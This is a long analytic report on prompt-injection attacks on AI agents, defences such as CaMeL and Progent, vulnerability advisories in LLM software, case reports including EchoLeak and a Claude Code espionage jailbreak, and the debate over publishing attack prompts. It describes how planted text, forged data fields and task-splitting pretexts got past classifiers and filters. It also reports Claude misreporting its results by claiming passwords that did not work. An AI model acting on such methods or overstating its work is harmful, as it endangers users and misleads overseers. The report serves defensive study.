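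Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent's task changes with every request, so a fixed set of permissions will usually be too broad or too narrow. Progent tries to solve this by having a language model derive a policy from each request and ordinary software enforce it. An agent asked to summarise messages might be allowed to read them but not to send any.

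This worked well in AgentDojo, but much less well elsewhere. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of tasks without a defence and 6.7 per cent with Progent. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, completion fell from 36.7 to 1.7 per cent. A policy written before the task's requirements are known often excludes tools that the agent turns out to need. Some of Progent's security on open-ended requests also comes from these exclusions, because the policy often allowed only tools for reading, which blocked the user's intended action as well as the attacker's.

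With Progent in place, the adapted attacks still succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Flash in 5 of the 24 AgentDojo pairs that left the action open.

### Designs that plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
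2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model, which cannot call tools, extracts it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and, before every tool call, checks the values against a security policy.

Suppose the wholesaler's employee from the earlier example asks which products on a supplier's page the firm already stocks. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the product names, looks up each name in the stock database and prints the matches. Text planted on the page might corrupt the list of names, but it cannot make the assistant change a price, because the program is written before the page is fetched and has no step that changes prices.

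This protection does not depend on recognising the planted text, so attackers gain little by rewording the attack. Adapted attacks succeeded between 0.0 and 1.8 per cent of the time on the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. The highest rate, on GPT-5.4-mini, came from seven successful attacks, all in the travel setting.

With CaMeL, the agents completed fewer tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 38 of the 57 tasks without CaMeL and 15 with it. The completion rate fell from 89.5 to 38.6 per cent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from 70.2 to 40.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell less for GPT-5.4-mini, from 77.2 to 52.6 per cent, but that model was already fairly resistant to attacks. On GPT-5.4-mini, Progent allowed about as few successful attacks as CaMeL and let the agent complete far more tasks, so the case for using CaMeL with that model has to rest on protection against stronger attackers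 than those in the test.

Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result and then decide how to use it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the restricted Python the model writes in keeps features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that descriptions of what each tool returns were necessary for reasonable performance. The paper describes writing them as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a firm with twenty stable tools, but less so for an agent that browses arbitrary websites.

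Writing the policies also takes work. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each setting would have needed its own extensive policies. They report that AgentDyn's developers recorded zero on all three measures for every model with CaMeL, meaning that no attack succeeded and no legitimate task was completed.

ROPE also tracks where values came from, but lets the agent plan as it goes. It blocks a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, unless that value traces back to the user. In the AutoDojo tests, it had one of the better balances between completing tasks and resisting attacks, and on AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3 per cent of tasks while adapted attacks succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time. Four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

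Results from one kind of agent may not carry over to another. *INFUSE* (2026) tested defences on agents that run shell commands. A control modelled on CaMeL barely changed the attack success rate, and Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations and did not port the full CaMeL system. One likely reason for the poor result is that a shell command can do almost anything, so a rule broad enough to allow the user's task may also allow the attacker's. It is much easier to write a rule for a tool with a single narrow function, such as looking up stock levels.

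### Forged data

Planted text can also do harm without instructing the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which the agent continues the user's task but acts on false information, such as a forged record of who wrote a message. Tools usually return data in labelled fields. An attacker who controls one field, such as the body of an email, can write text there that resembles the start of another record. Ordinary software would treat all of it as the body, but a model interprets formatting approximately and may accept the imitation as real.

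The researchers tested six models on 157 cases. The attacks succeeded between 31.3 and 43.3 per cent of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and between 33.3 and 100 per cent of the time on web pages. In a separate test of agents running GPT-5.2, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time against current defences, while forged data succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only for planted instructions would therefore underestimate the risk.

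Adding an unpredictable code to each field name, so that an attacker cannot imitate it, reduced the attack success rate on JSON to 3 per cent or less and barely reduced most models' accuracy. This defence works only for data with labelled fields or elements, and on web pages most attacks still succeeded if the attacker guessed the code. Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields also stopped most attacks, but accuracy on JSON fell by about 10 to 17 percentage points because addresses and file names need that punctuation.

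Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model is not enough to stop this attack, because the text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, which the plan then uses as designed. Choi and colleagues conclude that tracking where data came from can stop the attack, but only with detailed policies about which sources may supply which values.

Such policies are hardest to write when the user wants to rely on outside data. If someone asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, so a rule against paying accounts named in documents would block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones. The agent could ask the user to approve the account, but Choi and colleagues found that coding agents' approval requests may repeat forged information as fact. An approval screen would be more useful if ordinary software took the account number and the sender's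 identity directly from their sources and displayed them without the model's explanation.

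## Vulnerabilities and attacks recorded in deployed software

Security advisories and vulnerability databases record flaws found in deployed software, and case reports describe individual attacks and demonstrations in detail. Laboratory tests, by contrast, use applications that researchers have built or configured for the purpose. Most recorded flaws in AI software are familiar ones, such as a missing check on a file path, that an attacker can exploit without involving the model. Far fewer depend on what the model writes.

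### Early applications that ran model-written code

Developers often connect a model to other software with a framework, a library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex that supplies the connecting code. Early models were unreliable at arithmetic, so to do a calculation a framework might get a short Python program from the model, run it and return the answer. A user who got the model to write a different program could then run their own code on the application's server, which security researchers call remote code execution.

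Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for this flaw in 11 frameworks. Their program traced paths through the source code from the functions that application developers call to functions that execute code. It extracted 51 such paths in about 20 seconds, with a false positive rate of 13.7 per cent.

The search found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers, which identify individual vulnerabilities in public databases. Six scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale.

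Liu and colleagues then collected 51 applications that were likely to be vulnerable and attacked them through prompts. They succeeded against 17, with remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. Because of how the applications were chosen, this success rate can't be generalised to all applications built on models. Some of the other 34 may also have been vulnerable, since an attack could fail because the model answered unpredictably or a safeguard blocked the prompt, and another attempt might get past either. An attack could also fail because the application ran the code in an isolated process, which is much better protection.

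### What GitHub's advisories record

Advisories give a broader picture, since they cover every kind of flaw reported in a package. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for general terms such as "llm" and for the names of vendors, models and agent frameworks, and found 295 advisories covering 133 packages.

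Keyword searches also find irrelevant records. The researchers read each package's documentation and judged that 84 were built around language models and 16 were common supporting software, such as databases for similarity search. The other 33 had little to do with language models and accounted for 35 of the advisories, or about 12 per cent. The counts below include them.

| Weakness class | What goes wrong | Advisories |
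|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | Outside input can change code that the program generates and runs | 24 |
| CWE-77 | Outside input becomes part of a command | 22 |
| CWE-502 | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted stored data, which may run code | 22 |
| CWE-78 | Outside input becomes part of an operating-system command | 19 |
| CWE-79 | Outside input runs as a script in a web page | 19 |
| CWE-22 | A file path leads outside the intended folder | 18 |
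| CWE-1333 | A text-matching rule takes far too long on some inputs | 14 |
| CWE-770 | The program sets no limit on the resources it allocates | 12 |
| CWE-400 | An attacker can exhaust memory or computing power | 11 |
| CWE-89 | Outside input becomes part of a database query | 11 |

The researchers then drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the 260 that concerned relevant packages. Two of them independently gave each advisory one or more labels from OWASP's 2025 list and afterwards settled their differences. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.76 on a measure called Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on another called Gwet's AC1. If *A* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, both measures equal

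(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

but they estimate *C* differently. Suppose that each annotator gives a certain label to one advisory in ten, and that they agree about it on 95.7 per cent of advisories. Kappa puts chance agreement at 82 per cent and comes to 0.76. AC1 puts it at 18 per cent and comes to 0.95. Rare labels would therefore explain the gap between the two figures, and the annotators probably agreed on the great majority of decisions.

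Supply chain was the most common label, applied to 44 of the 100 advisories. Excessive agency followed with 20, prompt injection with 18, sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption with 17 each, and improper output handling with 12. No advisory received the labels for misinformation or system prompt leakage. The supply-chain figure is high partly because the researchers sampled GitHub's advisories, which concern packages that other developers build into their own software.

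Prompt injection was much more prominent in these advisories than in OWASP's raw incident counts. Of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, 13 were also labelled as excessive agency, improper output handling or both. This supports the idea that OWASP's count understated prompt injection because it recorded outcomes instead of causes, though the two sets of records also differ in other ways.

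The order of the labels ranked below supply chain is uncertain, because a random sample of this size leaves a margin of about six percentage points either way on a figure such as 18 per cent. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Shifat and colleagues report 63 advisories with one label and 37 with several, including 7 with at least three. That requires at least 144 labels, but the category totals sum to 136.

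The study's main finding is that AI software has produced no new class of weakness at the level of code. The study was unlikely to discover one, because advisory writers choose classes from an existing catalogue. But that catalogue has entries written for language models, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, and neither is among the ten most common.

The finding is also technically plausible, because a missing check is the same defect whether a visitor or a model wrote the text. Programmers can therefore find and repair many of these flaws with existing methods.

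A weakness class can be accurate without showing that a model was involved. In one advisory, an attacker's text influences the inputs that a model gives to a tool, and the system passes them unchecked to software that executes them. A command-injection label describes only the last step. GitHub's records have fields for the package, its affected versions, the severity and the weakness class, but none for the model's role, so a firm that wants to know which of its packages an attacker could reach through a planted email has to read the advisories one by one.

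### How often the model takes part

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, sorted flaws by whether an attack has to pass through the model. It does when the attack exploits an application that runs code the model writes. When a tampered model file runs code on loading, the flaw belongs to the surrounding software, because the attack succeeds before the model produces any output.

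LiLCVE is a collection of 116 vulnerabilities related to language models, of which 41 depend on the model and 75 are in surrounding software. Five researchers selected them from 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities that three public databases recorded in 230 open-source components. The components were listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. The ratio of 41 to 75 doesn't show how common the two kinds are among all the vulnerabilities in these components, because the researchers excluded the other 2,772 as unrelated to language models. The 41 that depend on the model are 1.4 per cent of the original 2,888.

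Of these 41 flaws, 20 involved code or expressions that the model wrote and the application executed. Another 7 involved database queries, and 7 involved an agent's choice of tools or the inputs it gave them. In 4 cases the application displayed model output unsafely, and in 3 it made a mistake interpreting structured output.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition. It studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, from training software to chat interfaces, and classified 81.5 per cent as conventional. Errors in handling file paths were the largest conventional group, with 121 cases.

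They considered the other 98 specific to language models. But more than half of these came from careless handling of resources such as model files and prompt templates, including 28 from loading model files unsafely. LiLCVE would count those as flaws in surrounding software. Only 24 of the 529 arose because an application failed to check a model's output. Of these, 11 let an attacker inject code or commands and 5 led to SQL injection.

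| Collection | Flaws considered | Test of the model's involvement | Flaws that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLCVE | 2,888 in components on Huntr's list | An attack has to pass through the model | 41 (1.4%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 in 77 AI projects | The application did not check model output | 24 (4.5%) |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 sampled GitHub advisories | Two annotators agreed on the prompt injection label | 18 (18%) |

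The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to show a rise over time. Shifat and colleagues removed unrelated packages before sampling, while the 2,888 flaws behind LiLCVE include many unrelated to language models. They also labelled how an attacker might reach a flaw, which is a looser test than whether the attack needs the model. Their advisories are more recent on average, so some of the difference may reflect the spread of agents, but these figures can't show how much.

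The flaws that depend on the model have high severity scores. In LiLCVE, 21 of the 41 were critical, the top category. Ma, Rong and colleagues report a larger share of critical flaws in this group than among flaws in the surrounding software, but they give the difference as 15.5 percentage points in the abstract and 28.8 in the body of the paper.

Both gaps are large, but the kinds of flaw involved probably explain much of each. When model output reaches an interpreter, an attacker can often run code, and flaws that allow this get high severity scores in any software. Severity scores also describe what an attack could do, not how often anyone attempts it.

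Wang and colleagues also looked for vulnerable versions online, using a search engine for internet-connected services to find installations of 21 projects. Of 353,211 matches, 63,243 responded. Based on their version numbers, 45.6 per cent of these had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for 91.6 per cent of the vulnerable services.

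This is the closest any of the three studies comes to a rate of vulnerability in deployed software. However, it combines conventional flaws with the few that involve the model, and leaves out services that cannot be reached from the public internet. A version number can also mislead if an operator has fixed the flaw without changing the version. The researchers did not look for signs that anyone had attacked these services.

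### One flaw from cause to fix

LlamaIndex lets people question a database in ordinary language. The model turns the question into an SQL query, which the framework runs. In the versions affected by CVE-2024-12911, LlamaIndex passed the model's SQL directly to the SQLite database engine without restricting what it could do, although answering questions only requires reading data. SQLite has a command that opens another database file, creating it if it does not exist. An attacker who could influence the model's SQL could therefore create files on the server.

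Ma, Rong and colleagues had AI repair tools try to fix this flaw. One tool added a filter that searched the SQL for dangerous keywords. The name of the file-opening command is also an ordinary English word, so the filter rejected harmless queries that contained that word.

LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, which lets an application forbid particular actions. The engine now refuses to open another file, however the command is written, and legitimate reads still work. SQLite runs inside the application and has no user accounts, so the authorizer does roughly what a read-only account would do in a larger database.

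The placement of the check also mattered in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed model-written HTML without removing scripts. A repair tool's fix cleaned text on the usual route to the screen but missed messages that took another route. The developers' fix cleaned all text just before display.

The experiment's 20 combinations of repair tool and model repaired, on average, 25.8 per cent of the flaws that depend on the application's model, 10.8 percentage points below the figure for flaws in the surrounding software. Depending on the tool, between 27 and 44 per cent of the failed attempts kept the application working but left an attack open. The developers' own fixes were also longer for model-dependent flaws, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for flaws in the surrounding software.

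It is less certain that the model's involvement is the reason such flaws are hard to repair. Before any adjustment, the odds of successfully repairing them were 0.58 times the odds for other flaws. After the researchers adjusted for all the factors they had measured, including severity and programming language, the ratio was 0.78, closer to no difference. They report no margin of error for the adjusted ratio, and 41 flaws is a small number for such a comparison.

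### Which flaws reach the records

Someone has to find a flaw and report it against a named package before it appears in an advisory, and the report usually needs a maintainer who will respond. Most advisories also have a fix, but about a fifth of those that Shifat and colleagues collected had none at the time. These conditions favour popular, well-maintained projects. Flaws in an assistant that a firm builds for its own staff, like the wholesaler's, will hardly ever appear. Many flaws in hosted services will also be missing, because the provider can repair its own servers without asking customers to install anything.

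Bounties also affect which flaws people find. Wang and colleagues took 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from Huntr, and LiLCVE began with Huntr's list of components, so projects and types of flaw that earn bounties are likely to be overrepresented. Because the studies share databases, their agreement that most flaws are conventional is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

A single flaw can have two CVE records, so counting records can overstate the number of flaws. JFrog, a security company, found that prompts could make Vanna.AI, a library for querying databases, execute code. A researcher independently discovered the same flaw and reported it through Huntr. The flaw received two numbers, CVE-2024-5565 and CVE-2024-5826.

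### EchoLeak

A case report can show that an attack worked on a real product, or that someone carried one out against real victims, but not how often either happens.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. An outsider could plant text in an email to an employee. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, its answer could include confidential information in a form that the employee's software sent to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

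The attack on Copilot was a third-party prompt injection that disclosed sensitive information. Copilot's access to internal files made the disclosure possible, and a failure to control its output let the data leave. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions, its filter for links in Copilot's answers, and the browser rules that limited which sites the page could contact.

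Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, demonstrated the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a full fix on its servers in May, and its advisory and Aim's account appeared on 11 June. This timeline comes from *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which relies heavily on Aim's account. Microsoft's advisory independently confirms that the flaw existed, but the details of the attack come mainly from Aim.

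According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the vulnerability a severity score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores reflect that an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or any action by the user, so the difference must come from something else, such as how far the damage was expected to extend.

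The only known theft of data through EchoLeak was Aim's demonstration, as Microsoft reported no known attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot collect private data and put it into a link, which the user then had to click. EchoLeak's main advance was that it didn't require a click.

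Such attacks can be hard to notice, so the absence of known victims is only partly reassuring. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, let attackers send data out from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's own network monitoring might not have detected the theft. Nobody has reported victims of that flaw either. A provider is better placed than its customers to search for past attacks, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it has looked.

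### A flaw in software for a coding model

CVE-2025-9141, since patched, was a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models on an organisation's own servers. It was in the parser that reads requests to use tools from Qwen3-Coder, a model designed for programming. The parser handled the model's text unsafely, so an attacker could execute code on the server.

Ma, Rong and colleagues use the flaw as an example of unsafe handling of model output. The parser is ordinary code with an ordinary defect, but the attack depends on what the model writes. Sandboxing every tool might not have protected an operator, because the parser reads the request before any tool runs.

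The vLLM project published the advisory itself, so there is little reason to doubt that the flaw existed. Like most advisories, though, it is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Whether this was a flaw in a coding assistant is more debatable, since it lay in software beneath the model and not in the program that a developer sees. It affected only installations that used this parser, so not all vLLM users were at risk.

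### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed what it calls a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

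The attack was a jailbreak by a malicious user. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. This resembles the mosaic prompting that Glukhov and colleagues described two years earlier. The operation mostly used standard, freely available security programs.

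Claude Code had no defective code to fix, so the case would not appear in a collection of advisories. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and starting work on detecting such campaigns earlier.

Almost all the public facts about the campaign come from Anthropic. It was in the best position to see how the group used Claude, and a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. But in its report Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other investigators could check against their own records. It also attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without presenting its evidence.

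The most quoted figure is that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic says it based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In one of the report's two examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples would be about 1 to 14 per cent, while Anthropic estimates human effort at 10 to 20 per cent.

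Either figure could make Claude seem more independent than it was. People chose the targets and approved the move to active attacks, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. These decisions took a few minutes and determined what Claude did for hours.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. For the same reason, its reports of success cannot establish which intrusions succeeded. Anthropic says it validated the successful ones but does not explain how.

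Anthropic suggests that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave, but it had information only about Claude. A group running an openly available model on its own computers would leave no usage records with any provider, so such campaigns are much less likely to become public in this way.

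## The arguments for and against publishing attack analyses

Anthropic described how the operators of the espionage campaign deceived Claude but left out the technical traces, and Kang and colleagues published only some of their attack prompts. Most people who publish an attack likewise release only part of their analysis, because they can release or withhold each part separately.

| Part of the analysis | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | What people dispute |
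|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Operators can take precautions | A reason to look for it | Whether to announce it before a fix |
| Its class and cause | Developers can check their own products for it | A direction for the search | Whether attackers already know the class |
| Success rates | Buyers can compare models and defences | Which model to try first | Whether test results carry over to real use |
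| Example prompts | Testers can check a repair or repeat a study | Text to copy or revise | How long a prompt keeps working |
| Code that produces attacks | Testers can rerun attacks after each update | New prompts when old ones stop working | Whether attackers could easily write it themselves |
| Harmful outputs | Reviewers can check the judge's verdicts | The forbidden text, with no jailbreak needed | Whether redacted extracts would be enough |

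*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, names some of these risks. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in attack research, an exact prompt. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person could work out, and an explanation of why filters miss program-like requests fits this description. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, as a list of the easiest models to jailbreak does.

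The attention hazard matters here because people often defend a publication by saying that its contents were already public. Bostrom answers that an adversary has countless ways to do harm, and learning which work best saves a long search. He adds that clumsy suppression can backfire, because trying to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable. He didn't weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his categories help describe a decision about publication but aren't enough to make it.

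Whether to publish harmful outputs is probably the easiest question to decide. A working procedure for a weapon is dangerous whichever model wrote it, and it remains dangerous after the model is repaired. A scam email is a milder case, since most readers already have examples in their spam folders. But withholding outputs makes a study harder to check, because judges often disagree about the same answers, and readers who can't see the answers can't tell how lenient the study's judge was.

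### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Which attackers fall within it depends on what the researchers release. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window extends the zone to people with almost no skill, while an explanation of why the attack works mainly helps people who can write their own prompts.

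Defenders gain from publication if they didn't know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone affected. Software flaws usually meet the last condition, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

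They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can change quickly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They were considering text generators and synthetic speech, not jailbreaks, and left out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress.

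Vulnerabilities in language models fall somewhere between software flaws and flaws in locks in how easily they can be fixed. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, though a quick fix may block only one wording of an attack. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't make them install a safer version, and malicious users won't want to. Prompt injection requires work from more organisations, because every firm has to restrict its own application.

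### The case for publication

Defenders and buyers need evidence that doesn't come from the seller. The TicketOracle experiment revealed differences between models that a firm couldn't have found in its own source code. Nasr and colleagues broke published defences, and a firm that had read only the original papers on those defences would have trusted the wrong products.

Buyers often need only the class of attack and the success rate, but developers testing a repair also want the prompts. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff writes that his own prompt injection competition produced more than 600,000 attacks, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have cited the work. Those citations are evidence of interest, but they don't establish that anyone used the data to build a better safeguard.

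Much published attack research may also be poor evidence. According to the abstract of *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, automated searches for jailbreaks have taken over much of the literature without anyone checking whether the results bear on real safety problems. Buyers may learn little from such work, while attackers still get text that works. This is a reason to run better experiments, but it also weakens the claim that every published jailbreak informs defenders.

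Publication also puts pressure on vendors, who can safely postpone a repair if no customer knows about the flaw. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on AI tools with familiar prompt injection problems. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others among the tools covered by mid-August. People had been discussing prompt injection for nearly three years by then, but customers who saw only their own vendor's advisories would not have learned how widespread the problem was.

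But a vendor under pressure can end up fixing mainly the reported examples, as OpenAI seems to have done in its update responding to Kang and colleagues. Where no full repair is available, the vendor may also adopt a filter that performs well on published attacks, because that is the easiest improvement to demonstrate.

Researchers who favour openness often say that attackers already know about the attacks being published. Different people discovered prompt injection independently, for example. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and others drew public attention to it later that year. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that independent discovery reduces the harm of publishing, but object to judging that harm by the most capable attackers alone, since a state agency may have found an attack that thousands of petty fraudsters have not. They also reject the argument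 that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could make it. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

Other researchers must also be able to repeat a result, which they can't do from Kang and colleagues' paper alone. Sharing prompts on request is a reasonable compromise, but the original researcher then decides who gets access and may refuse someone without a university address. Publishing the prompts doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the result either, because providers change hosted models and an old prompt may fail for reasons the new experimenter can't see.

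An organisation that can withhold a report for security reasons can also withhold one because it is inconvenient. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant in a red-teaming exercise, in which invited people attack a system to find its weaknesses, recounts that the report on the vulnerabilities they found was never published. The participant points to the date, January 2025, and leaves readers to infer the reason. Wired published a story about the work that August. This is one person's account.

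### The case for restraint

A working prompt takes almost no effort to copy. Exploits for conventional software often need some adaptation to the target, but a jailbreak template may have a blank where anyone can insert any request. Publishing one template can therefore help both scammers who want a letter and people who want malicious code, including many who could not have written the template.

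Older security tools give some reason for concern. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* reports that Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, became common in state-backed intrusions almost immediately after its release. Defenders of such tools reply that security teams need the same software to test their networks. They could add that a widely shared jailbreak template also reaches the provider, which may then block it. This second argument is strongest for a hosted model with active monitoring and much weaker for a model that people run on their own computers.

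A single prompt may also work on models from several vendors, so a researcher who tells only one vendor and publishes once that vendor has fixed the problem exposes the customers of the others. A joint embargo has to last as long as the slowest vendor needs, and each additional recipient could leak the attack. But private reporting never reaches everyone, and small developers and firms that have built applications on an affected model may learn about the problem only from a publication, though a description of the vulnerability class would usually be enough to warn them.

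A vulnerability class can also remain exploitable after one example is fixed. In conventional disclosure, the details become much less dangerous once people have installed the patch. But if a provider blocks one wording and the model still follows hundreds of variants, the published analysis continues to help attackers find the next one. However, researchers who waited for a complete solution to prompt injection might never publish, and outsiders would have little chance to contribute to one. This argument against publishing is therefore stronger for a particular template than for the class.

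### Should testers guard prompts like unpatched flaws?

The dispute over particular prompts became explicit in November 2025, when the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox criticised firms that test AI systems and post their attack prompts online. Security researchers generally agree not to immediately publish an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor has had no time to fix. Cox argued for similar care with attack prompts. She wrote that no security fix exists for these attacks, and that a system hardened against 50,000 prompts is still exposed to a nearly infinite number of variations. An attacker can revise one published prompt until it works. She concluded that testers who keep public collections of attack prompts endanger every client they have had.

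Miessler (2025) replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (operational security, or keeping useful details from an adversary). He compared attack prompts to modules for Metasploit, a widely used program that packages known exploits for testers. He argued that defenders learn from seeing how attacks work, and that a defence that stops 50 to 90 per cent of them is worth having. He also said that careful testers might share a technique or discuss a new class of attack, but don't publish the prompts that worked against clients. If that is the usual practice, much of Cox's charge about clients fails, but Miessler's evidence is his own conduct and that of his friends.

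Miessler gives no source for the range of 50 to 90 per cent, but it is plausible. In the *AutoDojo* tests on GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard reduced the success of adapted attacks by 47 per cent compared with no defence, and Progent, which limits tool calls, reduced it by 85 per cent. The comparison also shows a weakness in his case, because a developer can limit an agent's tools after reading only a description of the vulnerability class. Working prompts are more useful for training and testing classifiers.

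Miessler's other main argument was that serious attackers have long known how to build programs that combine and revise attack prompts, and that he could now get a model to build one with a single request. This fits the spread of automated attack methods, but it weakens the case for publishing as well as the case against it. If attacks are so easy to generate, a public collection adds little for either capable attackers or defenders. The people for whom it makes a difference are those who can copy a prompt but can't operate such a program, and he says little about them.

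Miessler also cited research by his own AI system, whose mixed results leaned towards the view that information helps defenders. That is weak support for a disputed factual claim. Both writers also have a commercial interest. Miessler works in AI security testing. Cox (2026) continued her criticism of such testing in *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, a newsletter issue in which she also advertised her training course on assessing threats to AI systems.

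The zero-day analogy fails because researchers usually withhold an exploit only until a patch makes it less harmful. If, as Cox claims, no patch exists, the case for caution is stronger, but there is also no date when researchers could stop withholding the attack.

### Embargoes on flaws that others can find with the same models

In April 2026, a related argument began on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security, over ordinary software flaws that researchers find with the help of language models. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, opened the thread with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, which described an unending flood of such reports. Under coordinated disclosure, a project keeps a reported flaw private during an agreed embargo while it prepares a fix. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could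 trivially find any flaw found with a model, and to give up embargoes for such flaws.

Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said in the thread that his team was already receiving duplicate reports from independent groups using language models while the first report was still under embargo. He gave no count, so his account shows that rediscovery happens but not how often. It would also leave out anyone who kept a discovery for an attack, since the duplicates came from people who reported what they found.

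Jacob Bachmeyer took the strongest position, arguing that maintainers should treat a flaw found with a public model as already public. He argued that secrecy slows work and that maintainers cannot know who else has run the same search. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, agreed that embargoes "now play against security". He thought the researcher's persistence mattered more than the model's strength, because someone could run a small model repeatedly and help it dig further.

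Greg Dahlman objected that a small model on a home computer can find some flaws, while others take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation to find. Flaws that expensive to find may well stay secret for the length of an embargo, especially as the list allows at most 14 days. He also argued that models have made flaws easier to find and report without making them correspondingly easier to fix, and that treating every report as an emergency would interrupt developers and slow the repairs.

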